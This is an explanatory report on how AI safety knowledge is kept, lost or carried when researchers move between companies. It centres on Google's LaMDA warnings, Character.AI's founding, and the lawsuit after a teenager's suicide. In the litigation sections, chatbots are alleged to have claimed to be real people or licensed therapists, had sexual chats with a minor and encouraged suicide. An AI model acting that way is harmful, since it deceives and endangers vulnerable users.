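# Safety Knowledge and Legal Responsibility When AI Researchers Change Companies

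## What safety knowledge is and how researchers change companies

Safety knowledge is what an organization has learned about how its artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm. Companies gain it partly by testing their systems and partly by running them. For example, a tester might get a chatbot to give dangerous advice, a user might complain, or a reviewer might explain why a feature should wait. Practices that produce safety knowledge include threat modeling (working out in advance how a system could fail or be misused), capability evaluations and incident reporting. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends all three, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

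Some AI researchers leave a company and later return to it. Suppose that several researchers at a large company hear colleagues warn that its experimental chatbot could harm vulnerable users. They leave, found a startup and release a similar chatbot. A few years later, the large company pays for the startup's technology and hires them back, and by then a user has been harmed. This raises the questions of whether the startup knew of the danger from its first day, whether the large company now knows what its returning staff learned while they were away, and which of the two, if either, is liable to the user's family. The main documented case involves Google and Character.AI, a chatbot startup whose cofounders had worked at Google and, as Fortune (2024) reported, rejoined it in August 2024. The startup has since faced lawsuits from families and filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai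 files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

### Where a company keeps what it has learned

Argote (2011) argues in *Organizational learning research* that an organization learns only when knowledge is stored where other members can reach it, even after the person who acquired it has left. Examples include tools, routines, social networks and a shared sense of who knows what. A slightly different division is more useful for an AI company, because contracts and courts treat documents, software, procedures and people differently. Its four stores are written reports, test sets and tools, routines, and personal memory. By Argote's test, personal memory does not count as the organization's knowledge, which is a large part of the problem when people leave.

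A red team is a group of testers who deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Suppose one spends a week testing a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner. In a few of the longer conversations, the chatbot urges a tester posing as a lonely teenager to keep the friendship secret from her parents. The team writes up this result, called a red-team finding, in a report with a date, an author and a list of recipients, so outsiders can later establish who received it and when.

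The team may also turn the finding into a test, such as two hundred scripted conversations with pretend teenagers and a program that flags any reply urging secrecy. Engineers run the test on every new version, so someone who has never read the report can catch the fault. But an engineer who does not know what the scripts leave out will read too much into a good score.

A launch review is a routine in which a child-safety reviewer must read a sample of a new character's conversations and sign a form before the character goes live. Staff can follow this rule without knowing which incident led to it. This works well, but it becomes a problem when someone facing a deadline questions the form and nobody can explain its purpose.

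Safety knowledge also includes tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down. The engineer who built the chatbot's safety filter remembers that it worked in short chats but failed in very long ones. She remembers two failed repairs, the more promising of which made the chatbot respond coldly to users in distress. She could write this down but never has. She can also tell from a page of transcript that a conversation is about to go wrong, but she would struggle to explain how.

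Her failed repairs gave her negative know-how, which is knowledge of what does not work or is unsafe. Much safety knowledge is of this kind. Negative know-how can be a trade secret, so an engineer who warns a new employer that an approach does not work may be giving away something the old employer owns.

An organization's institutional memory consists of the past lessons and reasons for decisions that it can still find and use. *Understanding Organizational Memory* describes it as storage plus retrieval, and cites earlier research suggesting that a company that uses its memory well can reduce some of the effects of losing staff. Retrieval is easier to neglect than storage. A company may still have a red-team report but be unable to find it because the only person who knew where to look has left. The protection also depends on recording the reasons for decisions in advance, because this is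 hard to do once the people who knew them have left.

### Four ways of changing companies

What a researcher brings along depends heavily on the legal form of the move. The table shows what normally moves, leaving aside theft and unusual contract terms. It is based on who owns what under each arrangement, not on a count of real moves.

| Move | Written reports | Test sets and tools | Routines | Personal memory |
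|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving to found a startup | Stay | Stay | Stay, though founders may rebuild some | Moves |
| Joining a rival | Stay | Stay | Stay; the rival has its own | Moves |
| Being acquired | Move | Move | Move, but may soon lapse | Moves with staff who accept jobs |
| Returning through a license-and-hire deal | Stay with the startup unless the contract includes them | Move as far as the license reaches | Stay with the startup | Moves with the new hires |

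A researcher who resigns to found a startup leaves the files behind because they belong to the employer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of judge-made rules that US courts often follow, sets out an agent's duty not to use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, as an employee does for an employer. Founders could lawfully set up their own launch review, but it would need a reviewer who did not build the product, and in a startup of a dozen people, everyone is building it. Founders who left because a review held up their work may not want another one anyway. They also remember only what the old company had found by the time they left, and don't learn what its testers discover later.

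Someone who joins a rival brings the same kind of memory to a company that already has reports, tests and reviews. Economists often assume that such a person brings useful knowledge. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, assume that AI workers carry tacit knowledge and working practices between firms. Their employment records from 2010 to 2022 show who moved where and how investors later valued the firms, but not what knowledge or practices the workers carried or whether any of it concerned safety. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) says that little is known about whether and how AI knowledge spreads when workers move.

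Routines may also spread between companies through the cumulative effect of many hires. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that when a few leading labs keep hiring from the same small pool, their habits converge, including how they evaluate models and talk about safety. The paper does not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the labs could come to share blind spots as well as good practices.

Acquisition is the only move that normally brings all four stores along. When a large technology company buys a startup mainly to obtain its staff, the deal is called an acqui-hire. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, gave the first formal description of the practice and asked why a buyer would pay for a whole company when it could simply offer the engineers jobs. They concluded that the main reason was social norms in Silicon Valley, which discouraged engineers from abandoning their investors.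 The buyer therefore gets the startup's safety files as a by-product of a deal made for other reasons, and may never open them. Nolan, in a law-review note on acqui-hires, describes buyers who keep the employees and drop the projects. A buyer that drops a product no longer has a reason to hold its launch review.

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires the founders and engineers it wants from a startup and pays the startup for a license to use its technology. It does not buy control of the startup, which continues as a separate company with the remaining staff. Foley & Lardner's *Lehot Shares Insights on AI Startup Acqui-Hiring* (2026) uses the term "license-and-hire", while others call these deals reverse acqui-hires. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, prefers "pracquisition", short for "practically an acquisition", and gives two reasons for the structure. It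 avoids the antitrust review that a large merger would trigger, so it is fast. The license fee also gives the startup's investors some money, which makes them less likely to sue the founders for leaving.

Neither reason has anything to do with safety records. If the license is largely meant to satisfy investors, the people negotiating it may never think to ask for the startup's incident logs. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) mentions deals that add access to data, which could include conversations in which users came to harm. Without such a term, a license-and-hire deal leaves the red-team reports with the startup while the people best able to explain them go to work for the large company. An acquisition would have kept the two together. Researchers who return to a former employer are in an even odder position, because its files may contain the warnings they heard there years earlier.

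The startup may then fail and sell its assets. Successor liability is the set of rules under which a buyer of a business is liable for the seller's past wrongs. A free-and-clear sale is a bankruptcy sale, under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, that passes assets to the buyer without earlier claims attached. A buyer might therefore obtain a startup's test sets and reports and owe nothing to the people whose injuries the reports describe.

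### Remembering, acting and knowing in law

When people say a company "knew" about a danger, they may mean that someone on its staff remembered it, that the organization acted on it, or that the law treats the organization as knowing it. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

An individual researcher may remember a safety finding only partly. She may recall for years that an old chatbot was unsafe for teenagers but forget which conversations showed it, or what the testers had to do to bring the behavior out. Remembering the conclusion is enough to make her uneasy about a new product, but it may not be enough for her to design a test.

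Acting on safety knowledge requires more people than the researcher who has it. She has to speak up, someone with power over the product has to listen, and the lesson has to become a test or review that remains after she leaves. *Pathways to AGI* draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that organizations often fail even when they have the necessary data, because they filter out danger signals or treat them as an administrative nuisance. Beer thought an organization needed a channel for alarms that bypassed ordinary reporting, and *Pathways to AGI* interprets red teams and incident reports as attempts to build one. This theory is not backed by measurements of AI companies, but it is a reason not to assume that a company will act on what its employees know.

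Under the legal rule of imputation, courts treat what an employee or other agent knows as known by the company. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that this rule applies whether or not the agent passed the information on. Lawyers also distinguish actual knowledge, which means knowing a fact, from having had reason to find it out.

A researcher may remember a safety finding that her new company fails to act on, and the law may still treat the company as knowing it. In an invented example, Ines tests a chatbot at a large company, Alder, finds that it stops steering suicidal users toward help in very long conversations, and writes a report. She then moves to a startup, Birch, to run safety for its companion app. She remembers the finding exactly and raises it once, but the head of product postpones dealing with it until after the launch, and Birch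 releases the app without a fix. A US court might well treat Birch as knowing about the danger, since the finding bears directly on the job Birch gave her. Her duty of confidentiality to Alder could change that result because, as DeMott notes, US courts generally make an exception for facts that an agent learned in confidence from someone else.

Suppose instead that Birch had hired Ines to buy computer chips. She would still remember the finding, but it would have no bearing on her duties, and the argument for treating Birch as knowing about it would be much weaker. Or suppose that she never mentions the finding, and a Birch engineer who has not heard of her reads about the same fault in a published paper and builds a safeguard. Birch then acts on the danger without using anything Ines remembers.

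The testers who worked with her at Alder have all left, and nobody at the company could now describe the fault. But her report is still on the server, so Alder's lawyers would have a hard time persuading a court that the company did not know about the danger.

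## Google's chatbot warnings and the founding of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), an experimental chatbot that the company declined to release. They left in 2021, founded Character.AI and returned to Google three years later. Most details about these moves come from a lawsuit Megan Garcia filed after her son's death, so it matters who asserts each fact and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

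The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which decided whether Garcia's case could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order's history is Garcia's version. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee her own account and attached filings from both sides, including a sworn declaration by Shazeer and a brief by her lawyers, who cite his deposition (his answers to their questions under oath). Many of his answers are redacted in the public copy.

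### The warnings at Google

The pair began working on chatbots at Google in 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They built one that could debate philosophy, chat about television and improvise puns about cows and horses, and pushed the company to release it, Fox Business reported in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

This fluency worried some of their colleagues. Garcia alleges that Google employees feared users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text", and she draws the reason for this fear from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The warning came partly from inside Google, where Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's lead authors, had co-led a team on AI ethics.

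Bender and colleagues argued that people in conversation guess what the other person believes and intends, and use the guess to fill in whatever the words leave out. Someone reading a letter from a stranger does the same, building up a rough picture of the writer, and readers bring this habit to a chatbot's text. But a language model learns from text alone which words tend to go together, and nobody's intentions lie behind its sentences. The researchers concluded that readers themselves supply any meaning they find there. They called the model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean.

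People also assume that someone is accountable for what they read. If a friend advises a teenager to stop taking her medication, the friend knows her and will have to answer for it. A chatbot can give the same advice just as warmly without anyone having decided to give it. This part of the warning is about readers, so it would hold even if Bender and colleagues were wrong about whether language models understand anything.

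"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly discussed models amplifying the prejudices in their training text, people trusting automated output too readily, and deliberate misuse, rather than risks to lonely teenagers. In a declaration for Garcia's lawsuit, Gebru quoted the broader warning in its closing paragraph that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". By her account, Google asked her to take her name off the paper and fired her in December 2020 after she asked for an explanation and refused. Nearly 2,700 Google employees objected publicly. Anyone working on chatbots at Google that winter would very likely have heard about the paper.

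*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) contains more detailed warnings and lists both founders among its sixty authors, with a note that they did the work while at Google. The paper came out in January 2022, after both had left.

The LaMDA team first wrote rules for the chatbot's replies, including bans on promoting self-harm and on sexually suggestive content. Volunteers and paid workers then held conversations with the chatbot, sometimes trying to provoke it, and three raters checked each reply against the rules. They marked 5,570 of 48,348 replies (11.5%) as harmful. The team trained a filter on these ratings. LaMDA drafted several replies to each message, and the filter removed those it scored as unsafe.

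The main safety result was that a larger model held better conversations but was not much safer. Safety improved when the team trained the model on the human ratings. Anyone who later built a bigger chatbot therefore had reason to expect that making it safe would take separate work.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not capture harms that develop slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each safety conversation lasted five to ten exchanges, which is too short for anyone to grow attached, and the age groups in the participant survey began at 18. The team also noted earlier research in which people applied social expectations to human-like systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human", and confided in chatbots that seemed to confide in them. They listed the chatbot's potential to manipulate users or exploit their trust as a subject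 for future research.

Google had a tested filter for replies that were harmful in themselves, such as one recommending self-harm, but had written only a sentence or two about how someone might be affected by talking to a pleasant, well-behaved chatbot every night for months.

### From the refusal to the return

Garcia alleges that the pair asked Google to release LaMDA in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness, by which it means reducing bias in its products. This claim has good support outside the lawsuit. Futurism cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Google gave safety as its reason. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind who was then at Google, also remembers being frustrated that LaMDA could not launch. According to ITPro, he recalls that many people at the company were skeptical of it and raised possible safety problems.

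The evidence is weaker on what Google meant by safety. Garcia's complaint also mentions "brand safety risks", meaning danger to Google's reputation. This overlaps with the risk to users, since a chatbot that hurts someone embarrasses its maker, but the difference matters to an engineer who is thinking of leaving. If he believes a product will hurt people, he should expect it to do so at any company. But he may think a little-known startup can ignore the objection if he believes his employer is only protecting its reputation.

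Garcia alleges that Google encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, and that they began working on their startup while still employed there. She also alleges "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something believed but not known first-hand, that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google. Shazeer denies this under oath. He says that his team began building a new model after founding the company, and that it drew on research he had published at Google but used none of Google's trade secrets, private code or private data. No trial has tested either account, because the parties agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle.

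No one disputes that the founders left Google, but the exact date is slightly uncertain. According to Garcia's complaint, both men left in November 2021, while her lawyers later said Shazeer left in October. Shazeer says that the new company raised about $43 million by the end of that year and had about ten employees in summer 2022, not long before it opened its chatbots to the public on the web. At that size, it was like the startup described in the previous section, where everyone who might review the product is also building it. Shazeer says the company hired a general counsel, its chief lawyer, in summer 2023.

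In March 2023 investors put another $150 million or so into Character.AI. Google became involved again that May, when the startup agreed to rent computing power from Google Cloud and Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Character.AI launched its mobile app around then. Shazeer confirms the cloud agreement but describes it as an ordinary purchase. He says the company had previously relied mainly on Microsoft and Oracle, and that it considered another provider before choosing Google.

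Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's 14-year-old son, had been using Character.AI for about ten months when he died by suicide in February 2024.

Character.AI announced its license-and-hire deal with Google on August 2, 2024. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and it also gave up its convertible note. In return, it received a non-exclusive license to the startup's language model and rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, along with several other key employees. Character.AI could license the model to others, but the defendants told the court in April 2025 that only Google had a license. Shazeer says Character.AI bought back all its outstanding shares, including his own, around the time of the deal. Neither his description of the deal nor the one in the order mentions any handover of safety tests or records of harm to users.

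The two sides disagree about whether the founders planned this from the start. Garcia's lawyers describe Character.AI as a way for Shazeer and Google to get around Google's safeguards while keeping the option to buy the technology back later. Shazeer swears he did not think of returning until about November 2023, two years after he left, and that he also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI about jobs. He says he wanted to do basic research that the startup was too small to support. Nothing in the public filings contradicts his timeline. The deal did reunite Google with its researchers, but that is weak evidence that anyone intended it in 2021.

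### How the product compared with the warnings

The table sets the warnings and rules that came out of Google's research on chatbots beside what Garcia and her lawyers allege about Character.AI.

| Warning or rule, 2021–2022 | Allegation about Character.AI |
|---|---|
| People assume that fluent text has an accountable speaker behind it (Bender and colleagues) | Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed typing dots and often claimed to be real people |
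| People respond socially to human-like systems even when they know better (Thoppilan and colleagues) | Characters played romantic partners and a therapist who claimed to have a license |
| The safety tests did not capture users becoming dependent (Thoppilan and colleagues) | By 2023, users spent an average of two hours a day with the chatbots |
| Replies should never be sexually suggestive or promote self-harm (Thoppilan and colleagues) | Chatbots had sexual conversations with a minor and encouraged suicide |
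| The age groups among those who tested LaMDA began at 18 (Thoppilan and colleagues) | The app carried an age rating of 12 and over until August 2024 |

Some of these allegations are stronger than others. Anyone with a phone could check the typing dots and the age rating. The claims about what the chatbots did to particular children never reached a jury, and the companies admitted no liability when they agreed to settle.

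The product's human-like features also differ in what they show about its developers. A model trained on human conversation may write "Uhm" simply because people do, but a developer has to add typing dots. The dots make software look like a person composing a message, which encourages users to make the assumption that Bender and colleagues had warned about. A character's claim to be real falls between these cases, because the developers may never have intended it but could have tested for it by asking the character whether it was real.

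The LaMDA researchers had already tested giving a chatbot a character. Thoppilan and colleagues had the chatbot play Mount Everest by starting the conversation with a single greeting in the mountain's voice, and raters found that 91 percent of its replies stayed in character. Character.AI let any user create a character by typing in a name, a description and a definition. This was a much larger use of role-play than the LaMDA team had tested with Mount Everest and a music recommender, roles to which users are less likely to become romantically attached.

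Character.AI eventually restricted what minors could do. By March 2025, a spokeswoman said that it had introduced new safety measures over the previous year, Insurance Journal reported. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age checks, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young users who had become emotionally dependent, a danger that the LaMDA tests had been unable to measure.

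The ban came more than a year after the founders left, while the company faced several lawsuits, so it is not evidence that anyone there had remembered Google's warnings. But it shows that Character.AI could separate minors from its main feature once it decided to. Shazeer says under oath that the company had enough capital throughout his time there, and if so, lack of money does not explain why it waited.

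Not everyone in 2021 saw the danger as clearly as people do now. The LaMDA paper mentioned emotional dependence in half a sentence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent research on treating AI systems as human and sorted twenty-one concerns into five categories, one of which covers affective risks, meaning those that involve people's emotions.

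### Whether the founders forgot or disagreed

The gap between the warnings and the product may have arisen because Google's safety knowledge was lost when the founders left, or because the founders knew about the warnings and decided to go ahead anyway. Better records and handovers would help prevent the loss of knowledge, but they would do little about people who already know the warning and think it is wrong.

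Some knowledge almost certainly stayed behind. Shazeer's sworn statement that he used none of Google's code or data protects him against a claim that he took its property. If it is true, it also means Character.AI started without Google's safety filter or its tens of thousands of rated replies. The launch process that had stopped LaMDA also stayed at Google, along with the people who ran it.

But the founders could have rebuilt much of this. They knew how the filter worked, and the LaMDA paper had made the rules and method public months before Character.AI's launch. The job was not huge either, since Thoppilan and colleagues reported that the human-rated data behind their improvements amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the text used to train the model. For a company with $43 million, leaving Google's tools behind would explain a delay in having good safety filters, but not a long period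 without them. It is hard to tell how far Character.AI did go without them, because what Garcia's lawyers wrote about the missing safeguards is redacted in her filings.

The founders are much less likely to have forgotten the warning itself. By most accounts, they left because Google refused to release their chatbot, and Character.AI launched about a year later. Their names are also on a paper that discusses safety at length, though one of sixty authors may not have read the section on limitations, let alone agreed with it. Still, Google had stopped the founders' own project, and people tend to remember the reason they were given for a decision like that.

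Shazeer's public remarks also fit disagreement better than forgetting. Garcia and her lawyers quote several podcasts from 2023, and he confirmed in his deposition that he was the speaker. He said that Google would "move too slow", whereas at Character.AI the attitude was "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". He wanted to "let people use it however they want". He also said that the product was meant to replace "your mom" rather than Google, which may have been a joke but suggests that he expected users to form close relationships with it. Opposing lawyers chose these quotations, and wanting to move fast does not imply indifference to harm. But the remarks show that he remembered Google's caution and found it excessive. Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* similarly describes both founders as frustrated by what they saw as red tape. All the podcast remarks are Shazeer's, so there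 is less evidence about De Freitas.

Shazeer says he left Google because he saw a chance to show what the technology could do through an entertainment app. His lawyers told the court that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" the decision. Even if that is true, he could still have known about safety warnings when he left. Garcia's lawyers say he admitted in his deposition that he knew the risks, but most of the answers they rely on are redacted.

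There was also a respectable case for disagreeing with Google about the risk of false statements, though it was a poor answer to the worry about attachment. An entertainment app does not need to be as accurate as a search engine, and users who choose to talk to a dragon queen know that she is fictional. Thoppilan and colleagues had themselves suggested that different applications might call for different levels of safety, depending on their risks and benefits. But the research that the LaMDA team cited had found that people respond socially to machines even when they know that they are talking to a machine, and a lovable fictional character might well strengthen that response.

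On the public evidence, the founders probably knew the general warning and disagreed with it, or at least thought it was a reason for Google to wait but not for them. They left Google's tools and routines behind but had the knowledge and money to replace them. Neither disagreement nor the loss of those tools and routines is a good explanation in the case of one specific danger, that a teenager would become dependent on a chatbot. Google had noticed that its tests could not detect this and had not yet built one that could, so the founders had no finding to forget or reject.

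### Google's position and what the founders brought back

Google argued in court that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but had only invested in the startup and sold it services. It also complained that Garcia's lawsuit treated all the defendants "as if they were one entity". Character.AI's spokeswoman went further in March 2025, telling reporters that "there is no ongoing relationship" between the companies. This is an odd description of a startup whose model Google had licensed and whose founders Google employed, although it may be accurate if she meant that the two companies no longer worked together.

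Even if Google is right that it did not design the app, the people who did may have learned about the dangers at Google. The court allowed Garcia's main claims against Google to proceed but did not decide what Google knew or did.

When Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google, they brought experience that few people there could have had. According to Garcia's lawyers, nearly two million people a day used Character.AI in 2023. Its founders had seen how users behave when they talk to human-like characters for hours, which the LaMDA tests had been too short to show. Google's own researchers had identified that gap, and the company was now in a position to fill it.

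Nothing in the court filings or Nolan's report suggests that it did so. In the founders' new jobs, according to the report, Shazeer helps lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Neither Nolan nor the lawyers on either side mention a safety test, rule or review that the two men introduced, changed or removed. Companies do not normally announce such changes in court filings or news reports, so some may have gone unmentioned. But Shazeer said he went back to do basic research, and neither job sounds like it would involve advising on child safety day to day.

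Google became less cautious after 2021, but it would be unfair to blame the founders for all of this change because it began well before they returned. According to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the company's responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored its products on their readiness for release. Child safety still required a score of 100 percent, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness. By the time Shazeer and De Freitas rejoined in 2024, Google's approach to releasing products was already closer to what they wanted than it had been when they left.

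Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, which has also faced lawsuits over the suicides of ChatGPT users. Google had less than two years to find out what he had learned at Character.AI and write it down.

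## What research finds about knowledge when experts leave or arrive

Research on other industries gives a rough idea of how much a company like Google can learn from a recruit like Shazeer, whether a company also learns from people who have left, and how quickly it loses knowledge. Most of these studies track engineers who invent things, and none track people who discover that an AI product is dangerous, so some findings apply to AI safety much better than others.

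### Using patents to trace knowledge

Many researchers count patent citations to trace how ideas pass from one engineer to another, because they can't observe this directly. A US patent names its inventors, its owner and the earlier patents the invention builds on. If an engineer's name appears on one chip maker's patent and later on another's, she has probably changed jobs. If her new employer's patents then cite those she filed at her old company, researchers count each citation as a use of her earlier ideas.

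The measure is rough. As Singh and Agrawal (2010) acknowledge in *Recruiting for Ideas*, applicants sometimes cite a patent to avoid a lawsuit or to clarify their own claims, and patent examiners add many citations themselves. These errors probably blur the results more than they bias them. An examiner has no obvious reason to favor the patents of a company that has just hired someone, as Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) argue in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*

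A bigger problem is that an engineer who never files another patent after moving disappears from the data. She may have stopped contributing, or her new job may be to teach her colleagues what she knows. A safety researcher who moved to a rival to run its launch reviews would be missing from the data too.

### What the hiring company gains

In the early 1980s, Korean and Taiwanese companies were far behind American ones in semiconductors, and they caught up partly by hiring people who had worked in the United States. *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) traces 28 engineers who made this move. They filed 72 patents before leaving and 82 afterward. The paper compares the patents cited in the later filings with similar patents that were not cited, and finds that the engineers kept building on their former employers' work. The sample is small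 and includes only people who were productive in both jobs. The citations are also better evidence of the engineers' habits than of what their new colleagues learned.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by the same researchers, studied engineers who had moved from US firms to foreign ones. Hiring was most likely to transfer knowledge when the new firm relied less on its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main line of technology.

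One knowledgeable recruit may improve safety less than these results suggest, even at a young company with no safety research of its own. An engineer can patent something in a side project without anyone else at the firm changing what they do, but a safety finding about a chatbot is useful only if it changes the main product.

A firm can also benefit from a recruit's ideas without learning them, since she can keep using them herself. To distinguish this from learning by the firm, Singh and Agrawal took 3,976 patents applied for between 1981 and 1990, in all fields of technology, each by a lone inventor who later joined another established firm. They paired each patent with one from the same year and technology class whose inventor had not changed firms. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent.

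| Citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

The study includes comparison patents because a firm entering a new field will cite more work in that field whether or not it hires anyone. Subtracting the small rise in citations to those patents leaves an extra 0.0246 citations per patent per year. After allowing for lasting differences between patents and for their age, Singh and Agrawal put the increase at 0.0283, which is 202 percent of the rate before the move. These citations are still rare, since the hiring firm went from citing each of a recruit's patents about once every seventy years to about once every twenty-five.

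Even before the move, the hiring firms were citing their future recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the comparison patents. Firms hire people whose work already interests them. An AI lab that hires a well-known safety researcher probably does the same, so if it adopts her methods after she arrives, it might have adopted them without hiring her.

Singh and Agrawal then examined who was making the new citations, using 2,543 more closely matched pairs in which the patents had similar citation records before the move and the inventors had similar experience. The recruit herself accounted for 46 percent of the increase, people who had already shared a patent with her for 22 percent, and everyone else at the firm for the remaining 32 percent. The recruit's share hardly shrank over time, though one might expect it to fall quickly as her colleagues picked up what she knew. Throughout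 the first eight years, she was responsible for more than a third of the firm's citations to her earlier work.

They do not claim that hiring caused the increase, because a firm might, for some other reason, start using an inventor's ideas around the time it hires her. But the difference between the recruit and her colleagues is hard to dismiss, and it supports Herbert Simon's warning, which they quote, that people should be careful about describing an organization as "knowing" something and should say where in it the knowledge is stored or who has learned it. By Argote's test of whether other members can reach the knowledge, much of what these firms gained did not become organizational knowledge.

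There may be good reasons for this. Singh and Agrawal point out that sharing knowledge takes time, and that employees do it only as long as it is worth their while. An engineer who teaches a colleague a useful technique can expect thanks and perhaps some help in return. If she instead explains why the colleague's new feature could hurt people, she is asking for a delay, and the users she protects will never hear about it. Safety knowledge therefore plausibly spreads less readily than inventions do, though this is my guess and not a published estimate.

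Founders of a small startup do not face this problem in the same way. Singh and Agrawal studied moves to established firms, where a recruit joins thousands of strangers. In a company of ten people, the founders and their close collaborators are nearly the whole staff, so a warning that the founders take seriously can reach everyone quickly. Google is far larger. If what Shazeer had learned about users spread there in the usual way, most of it stayed with him and his direct collaborators, and some of it left when he did.

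### What the old employer learns afterward

A company that loses an engineer can gain knowledge from her new employer, because she often stays in touch with her old colleagues. Corredoira and Rosenkopf looked for this effect among 154 semiconductor firms, using 450 moves between 1980 and 1994. For each pair of firms in each year, they counted how often the firm that had lost an inventor cited the firm that had hired her. They allowed for other explanations, such as alliances between the two firms, hiring in the opposite direction and similar technology.

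Losing an inventor raised these citations by 25 percent when the firms were in different regions, but made no significant difference when they were in the same metropolitan area or the same foreign country. Corredoira and Rosenkopf think neighboring firms already have so many ways of hearing about each other's work that one more friendship adds little.

The evidence that losing an inventor has an overall effect is stronger than the evidence that near and distant moves differ. Corredoira and Rosenkopf repeated the analysis with three other methods that allowed for lasting differences between pairs of firms, though each method had weaknesses. The overall effect still appeared with two of these methods, while the difference between near and distant moves appeared with only one, and weakly.

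Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not forgotten*, similarly found that about 50 percent more knowledge flowed to an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there. Because this result is about locations, some of the benefit may have gone to companies other than the one the inventor left.

Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two ways in which knowledge could flow back to a company that an engineer has left. The engineer may talk to her former colleagues, or they may start paying attention to her new employer's work because someone they respect has gone there. The two researchers expect the second effect to be stronger when the new employer is a startup that the industry does not yet take seriously. Google's researchers, for example, would probably have noticed Character.AI because former colleagues founded it.

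Neither route is likely to carry much safety knowledge. Paying attention to a startup works for patents and papers, which anyone can read, but its records of users in distress are private, so the engineer would have to talk about them. According to accounts that Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite, engineers in Silicon Valley do tell former colleagues things their employers want kept quiet, and they tend to expect the favor to be returned. An engineer is more likely to mention how fast her company's app is growing than to reveal that its chatbot is harming teenagers, because revealing the harm gets her nothing useful in return and may create evidence for a lawsuit.

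Many of the leading American AI labs are close together, in or near San Francisco, so this evidence suggests that one more departure would add little to what they already hear about each other.

### How organizations forget

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who wrote about industrial accidents, argued that the same accidents happen again because organizations have no memory; only people remember, and people move on. Similarly, if nobody can explain the purpose of a launch-review form, someone will eventually drop it to save time.

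Kletz argued from case histories. Economists who study forgetting often use a simple model:

K(t) = d·K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the organization's stock of useful experience at the start of month t. The number d, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. The last term, q(t−1), is the new experience gained during the previous month. In an aircraft factory, this might be the number of aircraft built, because workers learn by building them. If d equals 1, nobody forgets anything and K is the total of all past experience.

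Suppose a safety team retains 96 percent of its experience each month and then stops testing, so q is zero. It has about 92 percent of its original experience left after two months (0.96 × 0.96) and about 61 percent after a year (0.96¹²). Hardly anyone would notice a 4 percent loss in one month, but at this rate the team loses half its experience in about seventeen months.

If the team keeps testing at a steady rate, its stock grows until monthly losses equal monthly gains, at K = q/(1−d). In this example, that is twenty-five months' worth of testing. A team that has worked steadily for ten years has only about 5 percent more usable experience than one that has worked for six. The 96 percent monthly retention rate is an illustrative assumption, and the true rate at an AI lab could be very different.

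The model also treats forgetting as gradual, whereas a resignation removes a lot of knowledge at once. If one engineer holds a third of the team's experience and leaves on the day testing stops, the team will have only about 41 percent of its original stock a year later. And the model treats all kinds of knowledge alike. A set of test conversations on a server does not fade, although people may forget what it fails to cover. Some safety knowledge goes out of date even if everyone remembers it, because the company has replaced the chatbot it described.

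David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, measured how much organizational forgetting at ambulance companies came from paramedics' skills decaying and how much from paramedics leaving. They used records of trauma-related runs in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, which link each run to individual paramedics. Turnover had twice as large an effect as skill decay, so a company that relied on refresher courses would be addressing the smaller cause.

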